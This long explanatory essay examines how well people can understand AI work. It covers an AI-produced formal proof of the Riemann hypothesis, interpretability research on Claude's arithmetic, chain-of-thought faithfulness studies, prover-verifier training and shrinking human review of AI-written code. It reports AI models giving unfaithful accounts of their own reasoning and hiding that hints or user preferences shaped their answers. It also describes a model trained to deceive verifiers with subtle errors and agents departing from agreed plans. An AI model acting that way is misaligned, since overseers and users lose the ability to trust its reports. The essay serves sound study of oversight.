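People may struggle to understand an AI system's proof because AI systems prove things in their own way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tested this using Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few assumptions. They asked AI models to prove all 465 of its propositions. With each proposition, they gave the model a list of what it could cite: the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and all earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers compared the results with Euclid's proofs, using Thomas Heath's English translation, which records what each of those proofs relies on.

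They measured how similar two proofs are by comparing what they cite. If A and B are the two sets of citations, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If Euclid's proof cites three results and the model's cites four, and two are the same, then J = 2/5 = 0.4.

Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and the human one. The models also cited more basic material. Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40% of Opus's citations, against 13% in the human proofs. An extreme example is Proposition 18 of Book V: if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The model verified the claim directly from the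 definition of proportion, so the two proofs had no citations in common.

The 0.68 comes from three runs of a single model, Opus, so the similarity is hardly surprising. The comparison across models supports the same conclusion overall, but the models also differ from one another. Human experts and an automated judge found that Opus took a different route in about 27% of its proofs. For GPT-6 Astra, which only an automated judge assessed, the share was about 35%, and for Fable 5.1 it was only about 7%. Most of the other proofs followed the human route but cited it at a different level of detail, for instance by naming an assumption that Heath leaves unstated. Part of what the study calls style is therefore a tendency to make details explicit.

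The habit is hard to break, though. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations hardly changed. The researchers suspect the habit makes proofs harder to read, which seems plausible, but they did not test any readers. Opus also took a different route more often on harder propositions, from about 10% of the time where the human proof was short to 69% where it was longest. If that trend continues beyond Euclid, research-level proofs should look even less familiar.

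The final argument makes up only 6.6% of the Riemann code, and the rest builds the tools it needs. This is weak evidence of an alien method, because much of the rest is there only because Mathlib lacked many of the established theories the proof needs. A human team would have had to write those out too. Alpöge says the central idea descends from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov about a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge chose the setting in which he and Claude pursued it. The proof seems hard to understand more because the code is long and comes with no explanation than because its method is alien.

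### From checked to understood

Readers quickly worked out the overall plan of the proof, which Bartosz Naskręcki, who publishes as nasqret, lays out in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof takes sums over prime numbers and their powers and subtracts the expected value. It shows that certain combinations of these sums stay below about √x throughout long stretches, each from some large number Y to Y^(3/2). A zero of the zeta function with a real part above 1/2 would push them higher than that somewhere in such a stretch, so no such zero exists. Any nontrivial zero with a real part below 1/2 would have a mirror image with a real part above 1/2, so there are none of those either.

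The hard part is showing that the sums stay so small. Stepanov's argument uses a function that vanishes several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of about √X operations called theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Rubinstein's guide reduces the bound to thirteen simpler hypotheses, but does not fully prove any of them in prose. People can therefore explain why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but cannot yet give a readable account of why the bound holds.

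Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had described this situation three months earlier. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages, which the Riemann proof had completed to very different degrees by late November:

| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof |
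|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | finding an argument | complete |
| Verification | establishing that it is correct | complete within about a day |
| Exposition | writing it so that others can follow | partial guides, no full account |
| Acceptance | referees and other researchers digest the result and build on it | barely begun |
| Canonicalisation | the result enters textbooks in its best and most general form | not begun |

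Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage. It replaces the first proof of a theorem with the right one and connects the theorem to related results, and many applications become feasible only afterwards. AI has sped up proof generation and verification far more than the later stages, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them. He doubts that better AI writing would solve this completely. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where they struggled, so readers know where to concentrate, whereas polished AI prose can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

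Another result announced on the same day was much better understood. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He put first a proof about the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without internal friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had made heavy use of AI to show that such a flow can break down within a finite time. They released a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version.

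*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the rest of Tao's list. The next item was a readable but incomplete proof of a similar breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The last was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Alpöge had worked on all three.

So a proof does not become opaque just because an AI helped to find it. The Riemann proof is probably hard to understand because it uses so much mathematics. Torres relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that well. Sernau's rewrite made the code over 200 times shorter in five days, but people do not necessarily understand a shorter proof. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly, whereas the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas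 will take years.

### What a proof is for

Philosophers have argued about proofs like this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match (the four-colour theorem). They reduced the problem to a long list of cases and used a computer to check them because there were too many for people to check.

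In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are convincing, can in principle be written in a formal language, and are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read and check the whole argument. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the machine and its program, and Tymoczko held that this trust rests on experience, as it does in physics. He compared it to the trust that an imaginary community places in a mathematician called Simon, who is so gifted that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

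The following year, Paul Teller answered in *Computer Proof* that surveyability has nothing to do with whether something is a proof. In his view, people need it only because they cannot check that a proof is correct without it.

The Riemann proof is less surveyable than the four-color proof Tymoczko wrote about. People could read Appel and Haken's main argument, which left only the cases to a computer, while nobody has read most of the Riemann code. But unlike Simon's colleagues, who have only his word, anyone can test Claude's proof with a checker of their choice, because it exists as a complete formal object. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and under four minutes on a large machine to check it. If Teller is right about why surveyability matters, Lean has largely removed the need for it. Tymoczko would still be right that trust in the result depends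 partly on experience with software.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof nobody understands still lacks something important, because proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. Anyone who follows an intelligible proof can believe the theorem without taking someone else's word for it. They concede that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often trust results from outside their own field. But an intelligible proof contains ideas that others can discuss and reuse.

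Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Intelligibility can't be what makes a proof reliable, since the readable proof was in doubt while the unreadable one was correct. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger as a claim about what mathematicians want from proofs besides reliability.

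Some people want reliability most. Hales says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Langley, a programmer writing about proofs that software is correct, goes further in *We have proof automation now* (2026). He says that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. He makes exceptions for proofs that someone will have to adapt later and for proofs so complicated that they overwhelm the checker.

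For anyone who just needs the theorem, this view seems correct. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The proof now fully justifies the test, and nobody who uses the test has to read the proof's 17 million lines.

Mathematicians usually want more than to know that a theorem is true. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Someone with a list of true theorems can apply the ones that fit their problem, but can't use the list to work out which question to ask next. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis in their work for decades, for example, so confirming it changed less than a new method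 for studying primes would. The code presumably contains such a method.

### Who answers for the proof

The Association for Human Mathematics, which campaigns against dependence on AI companies, objected on the day of the announcement. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof document or even to understand it, and that this way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work.

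The statement also says that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The checks that people outside Anthropic carried out the following day resolved that doubt about as well as is possible in mathematics. The statement's point about responsibility holds up better. In Bovens's terms, the forum here is other mathematicians. Alpöge put his name to the proof and can answer for its correctness by pointing to the checks, but he often cannot yet tell a colleague why a particular step works.

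The association's fear of dependence also has some support. Volunteers ran the checks on their own machines, but Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to do so. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three companies' AI systems, and Anthropic's own staff produced the shorter proof. Mathematicians can now verify the result without trusting the company, but they still rely on AI to understand it.

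Other critics draw on older norms. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, including which steps are new and which are well known. She was writing about OpenAI's October papers, but the duty would apply to Alpöge too. Tao proposes a stricter rule, under which authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even after formal verification.

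Under that rule, Alpöge should have waited. But other number theorists would then have kept working towards a theorem that was already proved, and none of them could have started trying to explain the proof. It might have been enough to publish the code and withhold the credit that normally goes with a finished proof. Alpöge describes the release as only one step, and says he intends to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

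## A language model that misdescribes its own arithmetic, and ways to get usable explanations

The Riemann proof came without an explanation that people could follow. With language models, the problem is more often that a clear explanation is easy to get but may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer. This is hard to check because, according to Anthropic, Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes. In 2025, researchers at the company managed to check an explanation for one very small task, adding 36 and 59.

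### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, splits a sum into two calculations that run in parallel.

One calculation estimates the size of the answer. Parts of the model that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a part that represents a sum near 92. This estimate is slightly low, but it only has to be close. The other calculation finds only the last digit, but finds it exactly. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a memorised table gives 5 as the last digit of any such sum. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

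When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in the tens place. The researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before.

Claude's account is partly true, because the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, as most people do. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens. Instead, the model uses the rough estimate to place the answer in the nineties rather than the eighties.

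### How the researchers traced the method

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one by one explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" stand in for many of the original units. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and people can often recognise what those inputs have in common. To find out what a feature does during addition, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. A feature for numbers ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and one for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

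For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which others, and removed the features that barely affected the answer. The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested these hypotheses by changing features in the real model and checking how the output changed. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

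A similar test gives good evidence that Claude uses its table for last digits even when predicting the year in a journal citation. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when Claude predicts the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

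The evidence that the model does no carrying is weaker. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They may have missed a carrying step, though the two paths they found are enough to produce 95.

### Why the method and the account differ

Claude learned both to add and to talk about addition by predicting text, but the two skills came from predicting different things. Text contains many sums with no working shown, along with numbers that depend on a sum, such as the years in citations. Training strengthened whatever made the predictions of these numbers more accurate. The model had to produce each answer in one pass through its layers, without writing down intermediate steps, which may be why two parallel shortcuts worked well.

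The same body of text contains explanations of addition written by people, who carry the 1. A model that predicts these explanations well will describe carrying, however it adds numbers itself. No text described the two paths Claude uses, so Claude had no account of them to imitate, and predicting text does not involve comparing an explanation with the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add but lacks insight into how it does so.

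Training a model on a narrower task can produce a method that people understand completely. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network of the same general type only to add whole numbers. It learned to work digit by digit. They could verify its entire algorithm, including the rare cases that training tends to cover poorly, but the network can only do arithmetic.

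Claude's explanations can also be accurate. Lindsey and colleagues described to it a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which would point to a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. So preeclampsia was at least one of the real reasons for its original answer. A reader who had only Claude's explanations of the sum and the diagnosis could not have told which was faithful.

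### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude explained its sum after answering. Many newer models, known as reasoning models, write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text may be part of how they reach the answer rather than an account given afterwards. Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by putting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

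Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

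Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their final answers. The count doesn't establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

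The exact rates deserve little weight. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, but the rate for the same model was 39% in another experiment, which Young cites. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. Chua and Evans found a rate of 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, so reasoning training seems to help a great deal.

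Most delegated work, however, is unlike answering multiple-choice questions with planted hints. An AI agent may read a user's emails and notes and pick up what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They supplied a clue to the user's political or moral leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model had supposedly called.

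The researchers then asked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than asking whether it mentioned the clue, since a model can note the user's politics in passing and never admit to acting on them. They calculated the rate of unrecorded tailoring as

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR),

where CFR is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. For example, if 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records it for 30 of the 50, then UAR = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

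All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 0.07. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Some answers counted as unrecorded tailoring may have matched the user's preference by chance, since the model had only two sides to choose from and between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in each condition. Where that happened, reasoning that didn't mention the user's views was accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm stance without a clue, but they could not remove it. It affects the comparison between tool and message less, because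 the clue was worded identically in both.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly to tests of this kind, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's wording can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The point about omission seems right for explanations in general. If a doctor gives two real reasons for a diagnosis and leaves out a third, the explanation is incomplete but still true. That is less reassuring when the missing reason is the one that changed the answer.

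### Relying on a model's own account

Given these results, a reader should look again at an answer if the chain of thought includes a statement that the model picked it because the user seemed to want it. The absence of such a statement is much less informative, particularly when the model has been reading emails or documents. A long, careful-looking account isn't reassuring either. Young notes that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones in the experiment that put DeepSeek-R1 at 39%.

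A model's explanation can misdescribe how it reached an answer and still be a good argument for that answer. Claude's description of carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone can check it in a few seconds.

Understanding a result includes knowing when the method behind it would fail, and Claude's account of its arithmetic is misleading about that. A child who carries is most likely to slip on sums that need a carry, so a teacher testing the child would set plenty of those. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could be off by ten on a sum with no carry, and the teacher's test might miss this.

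### Teaching grandmasters without words

One way around the problem is to look for ideas inside the system instead of asking it for an explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person.

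Other work suggests why its ideas might be hard to put into words. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well.

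When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. Schut and colleagues compared the internal activity along a preferred line of play with the activity along an inferior one. They looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the inferior line. Such a vector picks out something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. With the inequality reversed, it picks out something that the preferred line avoids. The researchers called each vector a concept. To find advanced ones, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, trained for different lengths of time, disagreed about the best move.

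Most of the candidate concepts were useless because they applied to only one position or could not be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that any improvement came from the concept and not just from studying a stronger player. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

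The researchers then tested each vector for novelty by trying to rebuild it from two sets of patterns in the network's activity, one from AlphaZero's games and the other from games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. The surviving concepts are new in the sense that human games express them poorly, but some player may still have had the same idea.

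Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles that called for three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

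| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White could therefore give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 2 of 4 puzzles afterwards, up from 0 of 4.

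Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with only four participants it can't show more than that. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, instead of learning the particular concepts. The researchers doubt this, since players at that level look for strange moves anyway, but the study had no comparison group to test it.

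It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. One of them explained in detail what a queen move accomplished, including which opponent's move it prevented and which pawn it protected. But even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. The players seem to have acquired something closer to a feel for a technique than a principle they could write down for others.

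### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Most people who delegate work are not world champions and can't spend hours on puzzles. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make a model's ordinary written solutions easier to check. They used primary-school maths problems with known answers.

The researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. They then gave human contractors at most 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors had done this reliably with the original model's solutions, but became slower and less accurate with the trained model's.

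The remedy was a game between a large model, the "prover", and a much smaller one, the "verifier". The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It must convince the verifier in both, with a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role.

In each round of training, the researchers first train a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples that include attempts from previous rounds to fool the verifier. Then they train a fresh prover against it. In the version that worked best, a solution less convincing than the average for its problem and role gets a penalty of −1. A more convincing solution gains the amount by which its score exceeds that average if it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and loses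 that amount otherwise.

The aim is to get close to *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties are achievable together. Real language models don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

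Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. The contractors, who had played no part in the training, also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller made the training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

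The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. They suspected that part of it arose because the model had to find the answer and convince a reader in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable proof.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), keeps the solver fixed, so its accuracy does not suffer, and trains a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solutions seemed more legible, but the paper leaves measuring the improvement with human readers to future work. If the approach also works on harder problems, it would suit cases like the Riemann proof, where the result is already correct and people need a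 readable version.

### Persuasive but unfaithful explanations

An explanation that is easy to follow can persuade people without being faithful, and training a model to convince readers might make this worse. The sneaky prover, a model rewarded for fooling a reader, shows that this worry is realistic. As training went on, its wrong solutions contained fewer and subtler errors, and contractors caught them less often. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their human study had design flaws, but the result is what one would expect from that reward.

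They reply that prover-verifier training does not aim at faithfulness. Legibility, as they define it, lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the prover arrived at it, and they think correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier resist persuasion. This is a good reply for school mathematics, where everything that makes a solution right or wrong is on the page, so a reader who has checked every line doesn't need to know how the model found it.

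The reply works less well when the reader wants to know how the system reached its answer. Someone who suspects that an agent has flattered them wants to know what influenced its advice, and they can't learn that from a sound argument for the advice. An applicant with a legal right to know why a bank refused them credit also needs to know what influenced the decision. The method also has to be trained on problems with known answers, and many of the judgements people most want to check have no known answer.

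The translator is meant to be faithful as well as checkable, but it can be faithful only to the solution it receives. Given Claude's account of carrying the 1, even a perfect translator would only make that account clearer. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the computation inside the model to find out that no carrying took place, and such tracing rarely works well enough to use routinely.

Schut and colleagues have a better answer to the charge of persuasion, because AlphaZero wrote no explanation that could flatter or mislead anyone. The grandmasters saw the moves it preferred, in examples the researchers chose by measuring its internal activity. The researchers also judged the lessons by results on new puzzles, not by whether they felt illuminating. But a player can find the same move for a different reason, so matching AlphaZero on two puzzles out of four doesn't show that the grandmaster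 had learned the idea behind its choice. Four puzzles are also too few to show where the grandmaster's idea and AlphaZero's would lead to different moves.

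## Software written faster than people can review it

Software should be easier to check than an X-ray classifier, because anyone can run a program to see what it does, and programmers have long reviewed each other's code. Code review also spreads understanding of the code, but it depends on people reading code about as fast as others write it.

Suppose a programmer changes how an online shop calculates postage. The programmer submits a *pull request*, which is a request to merge the change into the shared code and shows every line added or removed. A colleague reads it and comments on particular lines, perhaps asking what happens to an order that weighs nothing, such as an emailed gift card. The programmer answers or fixes the code, and the colleague approves the change. Two people now know how the postage calculation works, so one can fix it when the other is away.

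*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes code review as fundamentally a matter of comprehension. It cites one study in which reviewers said their main challenge was understanding the change, and another in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release.

### How much code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have also cited 90% or more, counting scripts and experiments. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

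OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) doesn't give a share, but reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google was 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. The companies may count differently. Google adds that its engineers approve the code, but they could do so without reading it closely.

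Some staff at AI companies say they hardly read code any more. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have no real choice but to get one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

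These individual remarks can't show how common the experience is, but the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has said something similar about its whole product. Claude writes about 90% of the code, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Probably nobody had a complete mental model of most large programs before AI either, but each part had at least one person who had understood it well enough to write it.

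### More code and fewer comments

Outsiders can't see how carefully these companies' staff review code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public projects. Their sample covers 2,135 GitHub repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before agents wrote much code, with October 2025 to June 2026. The sample includes between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests from each quarter.

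The researchers identified AI use by looking for traces such as the signature that Claude Code adds to its changes. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share is higher because many tools leave none. The researchers also separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators" and take them to be automated, though they selected them by volume alone.

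A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The comment rate covers only reviewed changes.

| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
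| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The review rates probably make AI look worse than it is. They count every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories can dominate the result. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the June rates were 78.1% with detected AI use and 78.2% without. With the same weighting, the rate for high-volume accounts was 44% in June 2026, about the same as in early 2024, though with a wide margin of error. However, these accounts, whose changes people review least, increased their share of all merged changes from 4.7% to 15.2%.

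The fall in comments is more robust, and it is partly due to longer changes. The paper's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by nearly two-thirds, from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. The average number of comments on these changes fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each.

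Fewer comments could also mean better code, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. The line counts include files that programs generate and people rarely read. AI may not be the only cause, because comments fell by more than half even where the researchers detected no AI use. Some AI use may also have gone undetected. Regular contributors with no detected AI use more than doubled the amount of code they submitted over the period, which would be surprising if they had all written it by hand.

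The data is therefore fairly good evidence that people now comment less on each line of code, but weak evidence that they neglect AI-written changes in particular. Code review inside the companies could be better or worse than in these public projects.

### Four shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all but one used agents several times a week. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them.

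Before the agent started, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. They talked most about reviewing the result, which they found hard because they had not written the code. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code set it. Asking the agent for a correction meant more reading, because it might have changed other parts of the code too.

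One participant still read and approved every line because colleagues in meetings made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others had adopted shortcuts.

**Trusting the plan.** Several developers judged the agent's work by its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. But agents can depart from the plan. One participant described agents that make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. A plan can also be too vague to reveal a misunderstanding. In another participant's example, the plan is for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent builds exactly that, but the developer wanted a setting for how long the traveller stops.

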